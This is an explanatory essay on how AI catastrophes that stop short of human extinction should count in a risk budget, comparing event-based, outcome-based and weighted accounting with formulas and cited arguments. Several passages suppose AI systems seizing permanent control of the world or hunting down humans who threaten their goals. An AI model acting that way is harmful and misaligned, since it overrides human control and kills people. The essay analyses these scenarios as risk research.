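# Should AI catastrophes short of an existential one count in the risk budget?

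## What counts as an existential failure, and what falls short of one

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Philosophers and risk analysts use the term for the worst possible results of threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI failure could also kill millions or even billions of people but leave survivors who rebuild. People who work on these risks disagree about how much such a disaster matters compared with one from which humanity never recovers.

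The disagreement matters in practice once somebody sets a limit on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits that state how much risk is too much. One of their examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to do a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A risk budget caps the total probability of failure that a developer or a society will accept across all systems and years. The total matters because small risks accumulate. A constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year gives a roughly 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand years. For this reason, Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, describes a secure world as one where existential risk is low across all time, not just in any one year.

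Suppose a safety plan allows a 1% total chance of failure, and the project has a 2% chance of causing a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves civilization running. Depending on how the plan defines "failure," the pandemic risk could exceed the allowance, use up part of it, or not count against it at all.

### Why extinction is the wrong test

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) lists three forms the catastrophe can take: human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilization, and a civilization that continues in a terrible form it cannot escape. Ord also counts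 cases with some remote chance of recovery, so long as very little of humanity's potential remains (quoted in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis).

Extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humans and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people conserve giant pandas. The species would survive but lose its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction after a history as long as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* gives way to successors with the same intelligence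 and capacity for feeling.

Counting only extinction as an existential failure can also misdate the disaster. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that seizes the Earth and prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the loss came when the regime took over, long before the extinction.

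The number of deaths and the permanence of the damage are separate dimensions. Bostrom's classification accounts for both, with a scale of severity that runs from barely noticeable to "crushing" and a scale of scope that runs from a single person to nearly all future generations. Only a risk at the far end of both scales is existential. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) calls disasters "endurable" if people can recover from them or find ways to cope, and some of these disasters involve great destruction.

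A disaster that kills a very large number of people or disrupts the whole world, without itself ending or permanently crippling humanity's prospects, is a *sub-existential catastrophe*. *Mass-casualty event* is a looser term. It covers any event with many deaths, from the dozens that some laws specify up to billions, whatever the long-run effect. Four hypothetical disasters show how these terms come apart:

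- Case A: an AI-assisted pandemic kills 500 million people and leaves institutions standing.
- Case B: an AI-triggered war kills 90% of people and ends industry.
- Case C: AI systems take permanent control of the world with few deaths, and the future they create has little value.
- Case D: an AI-run attack on infrastructure kills 10,000 people.

None of the four cases is an extinction. B kills the most people and C the fewest, but C is the worst in terms of permanence. A, B and D are all mass-casualty events, but of different kinds. Case A would kill about 6% of the people now alive, which is a larger share than the 1918 influenza or either world war killed, according to figures in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015). *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020) takes its definition of a "global catastrophe"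 from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who exclude a disaster with 10,000 deaths, include one with 10 million, and leave the range between them vague. Case D would not meet that definition. Case C might not either, because, as MichaelA notes, a regime could take over the world for good with little bloodshed or economic damage.

### Eventual loss and expected loss

Case B is harder to classify. It leaves roughly 800 million people alive, and on the day after the war nobody knows whether their descendants will rebuild. Whether the war was an existential catastrophe then depends on a choice that Greaves describes.

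An existential catastrophe can be defined by its eventual outcome (*ex post*), as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. It can also be defined by the expected loss when it occurs (*ex ante*), as an event that destroys a large fraction of that future's expected value, however things turn out later. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

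Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for the expected-loss definition with a second example of a totalitarian regime, one that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Denying that its arrival is an existential catastrophe would be odd, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent an inescapable one, but so would calling the loss permanent if humanity did escape. The expected-loss definition avoids both problems by counting the takeover as a catastrophe when it happens and the later escape as a "eucatastrophe", an opposite event that restores most of what the takeover destroyed. Greaves has a similar case in which the chance of overthrowing the regime is about 1%. The takeover is then 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe under the eventual-loss definition, but certain to be one under the expected-loss definition.

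Greaves also gives the test a precise form. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is value, and $p$ is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports beforehand. $p_C$ is the same set adjusted on the supposition that $C$ happens, and $p_X$ is the set adjusted on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The left side is the expected loss of value from the event, and the bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction. $\alpha$ defines "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

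Case B can be simplified by assuming that survivors who rebuild regain the full value expected before the war, and that survivors who never rebuild regain none of it. The war's expected loss, as a fraction of the loss from extinction, is then the probability that they never rebuild. With $\alpha$ at 50%, the war is an existential catastrophe by expected loss if the chance of recovery is below one half. With $\alpha$ at 90%, the chance has to be below one tenth. If $\alpha$ is 50%, the chance of recovery was 40%, and the survivors do rebuild, the war was an existential catastrophe by expected loss but not by eventual loss. If recovery looked 80% likely and never came, the war was an existential catastrophe by eventual loss but not by expected loss.

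The adjustment from $p$ to $p_C$ has to reflect what an event causes. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is impossible to overthrow, though the public doesn't know this and still hopes to be rid of it. Discovering the truth would do no new damage, but ordinary conditional probability would make the discovery look like an existential catastrophe because it is strong evidence of a ruined future. Greaves therefore asks what an event would bring about, a procedure known as counterfactual imaging, which attributes the whole loss to the takeover. Similarly, an audit that exposes a hidden danger in an AI system reveals risk that the developer has already taken on, so the discovery doesn't use up more of the risk budget.

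Greaves prefers the expected-loss definition, with the added condition that the loss be permanent, but treats the eventual-loss definition as a respectable alternative. One reason is that the phrase "brings about" in the eventual-loss definition can be read too broadly. Helping a stranger across the road could, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, lead to a world dictatorship a century later. Read literally, the eventual-loss definition would then count helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe.

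### Three ways of counting

Besides a definition of existential failure, a risk budget needs a rule for events that fall outside that definition, and there are three candidates.

Under *event-based existential-only accounting*, only events that are themselves existential catastrophes count. Under *outcome-based existential-only accounting*, any event can count, but only by how much it changes the probability of an eventual existential catastrophe. Under *weighted accounting*, every catastrophe counts by its total expected loss of value, as a fraction of the loss from an existential catastrophe. This fraction is the catastrophe's weight, $w$, which is negative if the event lowers later risk by enough.

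If case B has a 20% chance that the survivors never rebuild and $\alpha$ is 50%, event-based accounting gives the war a weight of zero. Outcome-based accounting gives it 0.2, if the war has no other effect on later risk. Weighted accounting also requires an estimate of how much worse the recovered civilization would be. If it is likely to be 10% worse than the one it replaces, the weight is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1), or 0.28, not counting the deaths.

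*Beyond Existential Risk* has the general form of this sum. The paper applies it to deliberate actions, but it works equally well for disasters. Set the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding one and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with $b$ marking the baseline and $x$ the world in which the event happens. The change in expected value is

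$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The first term is the event's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Outcome-based accounting includes only the first term, while weighted accounting includes both.

The two existential-only methods are easy to confuse, and people with the same values can still disagree about which to use. Beckstead, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which cause extinction. Some of those who care most about the long-run future concentrate almost entirely on level 2. Beckstead shares their goal but argues that survivors of a level 1 event might never fully recover, and that such events are much more likely, so for most threats the two levels pose roughly similar total danger to humanity's future. Beckstead regards AI as the most debatable case.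 Someone certain that survivors always recover fully could safely use event-based accounting as a shortcut. Bostrom's position is closer to the outcome-based method. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, by whatever route. Bostrom adds that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on total existential risk, whether up or down, than through its direct benefit.

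Arguments that recovery might fail, or that the world would be more dangerous afterwards, therefore count only against event-based accounting. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues similarly that existential outcomes can come from several interacting processes, many of which would not seem to be even global catastrophic risks on their own. Greaves remarks that even the standard examples of existential catastrophe are bad mainly because of what follows them over the rest of history. Anyone who judges case C by its consequences therefore needs a reason to ignore the consequences of case A. Event-based accounting also changes abruptly at its threshold. With $\alpha$ at 50%, a war with a 49% chance of permanent collapse counts for nothing, while one with a 51% chance counts as much as extinction. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more broadly that the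 field's vocabulary has entrenched old rules of thumb and draws people away from calculating expected value.

The worry that survivors might build a worse world is an objection to both existential-only methods, because a future can lose a tenth of its value without any existential catastrophe. The claim that deaths and suffering matter in themselves is another. Greaves describes an extreme and admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in torment, and then life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction. Because the loss is not permanent, Greaves's preferred definition of existential catastrophe excludes it, so neither existential-only method would count it, while weighted accounting would count it in full.

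Weighted accounting measures deaths as a share of the value of the whole future, so anyone who thinks that killing 500 million people is intolerable whatever the future holds will reject it. *Democratising Risk* criticizes the underlying view, that failing to realize the future's potential value is itself the catastrophe, as techno-utopian. This objection applies to all three methods, since each relies on a judgment about which futures are worth having. Greaves similarly concedes that people who doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad need a different benchmark.

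| Case | Existential by eventual loss? | Existential by expected loss? | Event-based | Outcome-based | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic, 500 million dead | Only if permanent ruin follows from it | Very unlikely | Zero | Change in later existential risk | The same, plus the deaths and any lasting harm to the future |
| B: war, 90% dead | If survivors never rebuild | If the chance of recovery is low enough | Zero or full, depending on α | Chance of no recovery, plus change in later risk | The same, plus the deaths and any lasting harm to the future |
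| C: permanent AI control | Yes | Yes, even with a 1% chance of escape | Full | Full | Full |
| D: attack, 10,000 dead | Almost certainly not | No | Zero | Close to zero, unless it sets off or averts something larger | The same, plus the deaths |

With made-up numbers, a 2% chance of case A exceeds the safety plan's 1% allowance if "failure" covers any mass-casualty event. Under event-based accounting, it uses none of the allowance. If the pandemic would raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe by one percentage point, outcome-based accounting counts 2% of 1%, or a fiftieth of the allowance. If the pandemic's full weight is 0.05, weighted accounting counts a tenth of the allowance.

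## The argument for counting only existential failures

The case for leaving survivable catastrophes out of a risk budget goes back to a comparison of two nuclear wars. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He says most people believe the opposite. A simple count of deaths supports them, because the first war kills 99% of people and the second kills only 1% more.

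The reason is how long humanity's future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity's possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. Extinction would end that history, which the survivors of the 99% war could continue.

Parfit expects two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that extinction prevents as a loss. The other group cares little about that sum and values science, art and progress toward a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

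Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war have a future. If they regain everything by rebuilding and nothing otherwise, as assumed for case B, the expected loss from the 99% war is a share $1-r$ of humanity's future, where $r$ is the chance that they rebuild. Extinction loses the remaining $r$ as well. Parfit's ranking holds if this second loss is larger than the first, which requires $r$ to be above one half, and "very much greater" requires $r$ to be close to 1. If $r$ is 90%, the second loss is nine times the first, but the expected loss from the 99% war is still a tenth of humanity's future. Someone can therefore accept Parfit's ranking and still give a survivable war substantial weight in a risk budget.

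### Astronomical Waste and Maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) extends the reasoning beyond the Earth and estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. Bostrom estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes about $10^{17}$ operations per second. Each star could then support $10^{25}$ simulated people at a time, and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses $10^{38}$ potential lives, or about $10^{29}$ per second. On a more cautious estimate, which leaves out simulated minds and assumes 10 billion biological people around each star, more than $10^{13}$ potential lives would be lost per second.

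Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades, so whether settlement ever happens matters much more than when. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. He argues that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

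The same exchange rate makes a temporary setback look trivial. Suppose that case B, the AI-triggered war that kills 90% of people, delays settlement by 1,000 years and does no other lasting damage. The delay is then about as bad as a one-in-a-million increase in existential risk. Even on the cautious estimate, the war's more than seven billion deaths are a smaller loss than that from a thousandth of a second of delay.

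The argument works without space travel too. If the Earth keeps its present population for a billion years and people live to 80, about $10^{17}$ people will be born. The deaths in case B are less than a ten-millionth of that number.

Bostrom argues that many people who are not utilitarians should accept the conclusion. They can value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness. But they need to accept that a good life counts for no less when many other people also have good lives, and that it counts equally whenever it takes place. Bostrom thinks even these conditions can be loosened somewhat.

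Bostrom later turned this reasoning into Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom meant it for people pursuing the impartial good and called it a rule of thumb "at best". A reader replying to *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, cited this caveat and objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. The reader proposed judging Maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might have adopted.

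*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a stricter version that can be false. It says that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall must also be near the best at reducing existential risk. For example, any action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk.

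A risk budget needs something closer to the strict version. A donor who uses Maxipok to choose among charities can tolerate some wrong answers, because the errors may go in either direction. A developer who gives every survivable catastrophe a weight of zero, when the true weights are mostly positive, errs in the same direction each time, and the errors add up across the systems and years the budget covers.

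### The argument in four premises

Beckstead reduces the existential-only position to two claims: that the value of the very long-term future overwhelms all other moral considerations, and that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its long-term prospects relatively unchanged. He associates the position with part of the effective altruism movement and with two research groups: the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

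The claim about recovery combines three assumptions that could fail separately. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The long-run future holds nearly all the value at stake.
2. The survivors of a sub-existential catastrophe recover.
3. The recovered civilization faces no greater risk of a later existential catastrophe than the old one did.
4. If the recovered civilization avoids such a catastrophe, its future is about as good as the old one's would have been.

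If all four are true, a sub-existential catastrophe does almost no harm compared with an existential one, and a risk budget can leave it out, an approach called event-based accounting.

Premise 1 makes the deaths small in comparison. Bostrom considers what happens without it, on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that we have obligations to people who exist now or will exist, but no general reason to bring about additional happy lives. Extinction is then bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people already alive. In 2003 that meant a loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which Bostrom puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but it would no longer outweigh everything else. By the same reckoning, case B is about 90% as bad as extinction, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

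Bostrom adds that people alive today might have a small chance, perhaps 1%, of living long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. The future could then be astronomically valuable even on a person-affecting view. But only people who survive until then would benefit, so saving the species would not be enough. Case B would still take that chance away from 90% of people alive today.

Accepting premise 1 makes the other three harder to defend, because the arithmetic that makes the war's deaths look negligible also makes a slight chance of permanent failure look enormous. If there could be $10^{17}$ future lives on Earth, a 1% chance that the survivors of case B never rebuild is an expected loss of $10^{15}$ lives, more than 100,000 times the number who die in the war.

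Premise 2 therefore has to be almost certain, and how certain depends on how common survivable catastrophes are. If they are 20 times as likely as existential ones, a 5% chance of never recovering from one doubles the total risk to humanity's future. In that case, outcome-based accounting still works but event-based accounting does not.

The argument needs premise 3 because a civilization could recover completely and then destroy itself. If case B made a later existential catastrophe five percentage points more likely, the war would be at least a twentieth as bad as extinction, even if recovery were guaranteed. Outcome-based accounting also includes this added risk. If the survivors were more careful than people are today, premise 3 would be true, but the war's weight would be negative rather than zero.

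Both existential-only methods depend on premise 4. *Beyond Existential Risk* has an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of such an extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favors the world government. But if $K$ is the value of the future without that government, provided that humanity survives, the change in expected value is

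$$(1.00-0.99)K+1.00\,(0.95K-K)=-0.04K$$

The world government gains 1% of $K$ through safety and loses 5% through a worse future. A pandemic that led to such a government could do the same lasting damage without making extinction any more likely. Only weighted accounting would count that damage. Bostrom defends premise 4 by claiming that likely futures are nearly all either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and rejects it.

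### The argument applied to AI

Another reason some people who worry about AI concentrate on existential failures is that they doubt anyone would survive a disaster caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. Beckstead quotes an argument by Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI. Muehlhauser points out that humans are smart and adaptable, and that enough people to preserve the species could survive a nuclear war, an engineered virus or a supervolcano in bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. But a superintelligence, unlike a virus, could "intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" who threatened its goals. Muehlhauser concludes that AI is more likely than other dangers to cause an existential catastrophe rather than a "merely billions dead catastrophe".

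The four premises give survivable catastrophes little weight, whereas Muehlhauser argues that they are unlikely. If AI disasters almost never stop short of an existential catastrophe, all three accounting methods give a developer nearly the same total. But Muehlhauser's argument applies only to an AI that acts against humans and is powerful enough to defeat them. People could also use weaker AI to kill millions. Beckstead tentatively suggests that deliberate misuse of advanced AI is more likely than extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

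Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has made the best-known statements about trading survivable disasters against extinction. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. He says there that developers don't need to make AGI perfectly safe. If they could build a powerful AGI that completed a "pivotal" task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, he writes, "I'll take it". A pivotal task is one that prevents anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

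The remark describes how far Yudkowsky thinks developers are from even a minimal standard. He calls smaller chances of killing fewer people "a nice luxury" and says almost all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that anyone survives. He thinks developers who got that far could probably reduce the danger to below 5% with slightly more effort. He also thinks developers have to succeed on their first attempt with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

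Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept the same bargain. If everyone will almost certainly die otherwise, even a 50% chance that everyone dies is an improvement. The remark therefore depends on a bleak forecast and doesn't need premise 1. Under a milder forecast, the two ways of thinking can give different answers. If the pivotal task would remove a 2% risk of extinction but carry a 49% chance of killing a billion people, it would prevent about 160 million expected deaths among people alive today and cause 490 million, yet event-based accounting would still favor it.

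Yudkowsky made a similar comparison with nuclear war in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wrote that diplomats should make preventing extinction from AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that the nuclear risk would come from another country retaliating against a conventional strike, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense. He called the policy a "horrible" last resort and insisted on being honest about its consequences.

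Nuclear war can rank below extinction and still count. If a nuclear war is a fifth as bad as extinction, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies up to five additional points of nuclear risk, or up to two if the war is half as bad. Yudkowsky's policy is compatible with either weight if the danger from AI is high enough and the ban reduces it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, return to the rarity of survivable disasters in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, so a survivable AI disaster would almost have to come from a much less capable system. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon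 that decimates the population.

That example closely resembles case A, the AI-assisted pandemic that kills 500 million people. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a developer could cause such a pandemic with a weaker system and would have to decide whether to count it. Muehlhauser's point about hunting down survivors doesn't help with that decision. To justify leaving the pandemic out of the budget, the developer needs the four premises.

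### What the argument allows

Under existential-only accounting, deaths in lesser catastrophes should not influence a decision that also affects existential risk. Someone can accept this and still think those deaths matter. Parfit says that a war killing 99% of people would be worse than peace. Maxipok applies only to efforts to do good impartially, which leaves room for laws, promises and duties to particular people.

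Suppose a developer must choose between two AI systems. System X has a 1% chance of causing extinction and no chance of causing case A. System Y has a 0.9% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing case A. Event-based accounting favors Y, and so does outcome-based accounting if the pandemic would not affect later existential risk. But among people alive today, choosing Y prevents about 8 million expected deaths from extinction and adds 50 million from the pandemic. Under weighted accounting, Y is the better choice only if the pandemic's weight is below 0.01, because 10% of 0.01 equals the 0.1-percentage-point difference in extinction risk. Someone who chooses Y can still regard 500 million deaths as horrific, and could choose the system with the lower pandemic risk if the extinction risks were equal.

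Parfit compared how bad different outcomes would be, and Bostrom asked what altruists should work on. A risk budget also limits the danger that a developer may impose on other people. Someone could use all four premises to decide which research to fund and still deny that any company may take a 10% chance of killing 500 million people. They could keep the pandemic out of the existential budget and set a separate limit for it.

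## How to calculate the weight of a survivable catastrophe

Under weighted accounting, the choice between systems X and Y depends on whether the pandemic's weight is above or below 0.01. The weight depends on whether the survivors recover, whether they then avoid an existential catastrophe, and how good their future is if they do, so the death toll alone isn't enough to calculate it.

### The formula

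As before, $P_b$ is the baseline probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, $K_b$ is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, and a future with such a catastrophe counts as zero. Humanity's baseline prospects are therefore worth $P_bK_b$, and an existential catastrophe today would destroy all of that value. The loss is less than $K_b$ because humanity might have suffered an existential catastrophe later anyway.

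Now suppose the event happens. The survivors recover with probability $R$, which means that they regain modern technology or never lose it. If they recover, they avoid a later existential catastrophe with probability $P_r$. If they manage that as well, the expected value of their future is $K_r$. To keep the sum simple, survivors who never recover count as zero. Humanity's prospects after the event are worth $RP_rK_r$, and the event's weight is the loss as a fraction of what an existential catastrophe would cost:

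$$w=\frac{P_bK_b-R\,P_rK_r}{P_bK_b}=1-R\cdot s\cdot q$$

Here $s=P_r/P_b$ is the chance of avoiding a later existential catastrophe after recovery, relative to the chance without the event, and $q=K_r/K_b$ is the value of the resulting future relative to the one lost. For case B, the AI-triggered war, the earlier weight of 0.28 came from $R=0.8$, $s=1$ and $q=0.9$. The formula leaves out the deaths, so anyone who gives them separate moral weight has to add it.

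Event-based accounting sets $w=0$ for every event below its threshold. Outcome-based accounting assumes $q=1$, which gives $w=1-Rs$. Weighted accounting uses $R$, $s$ and $q$, which adds $Rs(1-q)$ to the outcome-based figure. In the vocabulary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, $1-Rs$ is the event's existential impact and $Rs(1-q)$ is its trajectory impact, where both are losses expressed as shares of $P_bK_b$.

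Because $s$ is a ratio, the same increase in later risk weighs more for a pessimist. Suppose a pandemic makes a later existential catastrophe five percentage points more likely. If someone thought humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding one, their estimate falls to 85%, a relative loss of about 6%. For someone who started at 30%, it falls to 25%, a relative loss of about 17%. A disaster that makes the world safer can also raise an optimist's estimate by less, since the chance of survival can't exceed 100%. If the chance was already 98%, $s$ can't exceed about 1.02.

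The three terms don't have to be independent, but each estimate has to assume that the previous step succeeded. For example, a war might be equally likely to be mild, with certain recovery and $s=0.9$, or severe, with a 50% chance of recovery and $s=0.5$. Overall, $R$ is 0.75. Two thirds of the recoveries follow the mild war, so the right value of $s$ is about 0.77, not the simple average of 0.7. Using 0.7 would give an outcome-based weight of 0.475 instead of the correct 0.425.

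### A worked example and the break-even rule

With the invented values $R=0.95$, $s=0.97$ and $q=0.95$, the product is about 0.875, so the weight is about 0.125. Leaving out $q$ lowers the weight to about 0.08. If a project has a 1% chance of an existential failure and a 5% chance of this lesser catastrophe, weighted accounting adds about 0.6 percentage points to the 1% existential risk. Outcome-based accounting adds about 0.4, and event-based accounting adds nothing.

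With these values, the survivors recover 19 times out of 20, and their later prospects are nearly as good as before. The catastrophe is still about an eighth as bad as an existential one, because the small losses add up. When all three terms are close to 1, the weight is roughly the sum of the amounts by which they fall short of 1, which here is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.13.

A more hopeful set of values, also invented, is $R=0.99$, $s=1.02$ and $q=1$. The product is slightly more than 1, so the weight is about −0.01, and a 5% chance of the catastrophe would subtract 0.05 points from the total. An $s$ of 1.02 could mean that the catastrophe frightens people into being more careful and raises their chance of avoiding an existential one from 80% to 81.6%. If that chance stayed at 80%, the weight would be +0.01. Nobody can estimate $s$ that finely, so the sign of a weight this small means very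 little.

If $p_c$ is the probability of a survivable catastrophe and $p_e$ the probability of an existential one, the two classes contribute equally to the total when

$$w=\frac{p_e}{p_c}$$

If a survivable catastrophe has a probability of 5% and an existential one has a probability of 1%, the break-even weight is 0.2. The weight of 0.125 is lower, so existential catastrophes still account for most of the total. At that weight, a survivable catastrophe would have to be eight times as likely as an existential one to contribute equally.

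The rule compares totals, and a class that falls below break-even still counts in the budget. The rule also doesn't determine which danger to work on first. At a weight of 0.125, removing one percentage point of existential risk does as much good as removing eight points of survivable risk, however large the two totals are. A developer who could remove ten points of pandemic risk with the same effort should do that instead.

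### Beckstead's "dual focus"

In 2015, Beckstead made this comparison without the algebra to defend a "dual focus" on preventing both extinction and disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

He multiplies the probability of a lesser catastrophe by the chance that civilization never fully recovers from it, and guesses that the result is "in the same rough ballpark" as the risk from extinction events. He has in mind threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and geoengineering. He believes that most people who prefer to concentrate on extinction already agree that lesser catastrophes are much more likely, so the main dispute is over how much weight to give them.

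Failing to "fully recover" can mean a drop in any of the formula's three terms. Beckstead's examples include scientific institutions that never return, which would lower $R$, and another disaster that strikes while progress is stalled, which would lower $s$. A culture hostile to open societies could also take hold permanently, which would lower $q$.

Beckstead gives no figures for these possibilities, saying only that recovery is significantly more likely than not and that its probability is highly uncertain. But a lesser catastrophe can matter as much as extinction, even if it would only slightly reduce humanity's prospects, when it is much more likely. Suppose a threat has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of causing a lesser catastrophe. The break-even weight is 0.1/5, or 0.02, so the two risks are equally important if humanity would lose 2% of its prospects in the lesser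 catastrophe.

Uncertainty about the weight doesn't justify setting it to zero either, because the expected loss depends on the average of the plausible weights. Someone who is 90% sure that a catastrophe would have no lasting effect, but gives a 10% chance to a weight of 0.5, should use 0.05. In the same example, that weight would make the lesser catastrophe more than twice as important as extinction.

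The argument is weaker when the lesser catastrophe is not much more likely than extinction. Beckstead writes that he sees no way to rule out that such a catastrophe would affect humanity's ultimate fate, but this shows only that its weight could be above zero. If it is just three times as likely as extinction, it needs a weight of about a third to matter as much in total. Beckstead says advanced AI may be an exception because AI may be about as likely to cause extinction as a less extreme disaster. The break-even weight would then be close to 1, and few survivable catastrophes could have a weight that high.

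Beckstead mentions other reasons for a dual focus that don't depend on the weight. Work on lesser catastrophes may attract broader support, society may find it easier to plan for them, and long-term potential may be the wrong thing to maximize.

### Arepo's calculator

In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who writes as Arepo (2023) tries to quantify what happens after a collapse. The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how civilization reached it. Two of the seven states are final: extinction and becoming interstellar, which means having self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems or reaching lasting safety in some other way.

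The other five states can lead to one another. The user of the calculator supplies the probabilities, and Arepo's own example uses these:

| Current state | Meaning | Chances of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Current time of perils | The world since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 | 46% multiplanetary, 21% future time of perils, 14% industrial, 7% preindustrial, 7% extinction, 5% interstellar |
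| Preindustrial | Technology from before the industrial revolution | 85% industrial, 15% extinction |
| Industrial | Industry, but no technology able to wreck civilization | 98% future time of perils, 2% extinction |
| Future time of perils | Technology able to wreck civilization, after at least one serious setback | 42% industrial, 22% preindustrial, 22% extinction, 13% multiplanetary, 1% interstellar |
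| Multiplanetary | At least two isolated settlements, each able to carry on alone | 71% interstellar, 25% future time of perils, 3% extinction, 1% industrial |

Arepo separates the current time of perils from future ones because later civilizations would start from a different position. They would have to get through their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis with almost no fossil fuels left, but they could learn from a past disaster and study old technology.

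The calculator first works out the chance of eventually becoming interstellar from each state. That chance is the average of the chances from all the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Interstellar counts as 1 and extinction as 0. Because civilization can fall and rebuild repeatedly, the calculator has to solve for all the states together. In the example, the chance is 0.78 from the multiplanetary state, 0.28 from a future time of perils, 0.27 from the industrial state and 0.23 from the preindustrial state. For the current time of perils, the sum is

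$$0.05+0.46(0.78)+0.21(0.28)+0.14(0.27)+0.07(0.23)\approx 0.52$$

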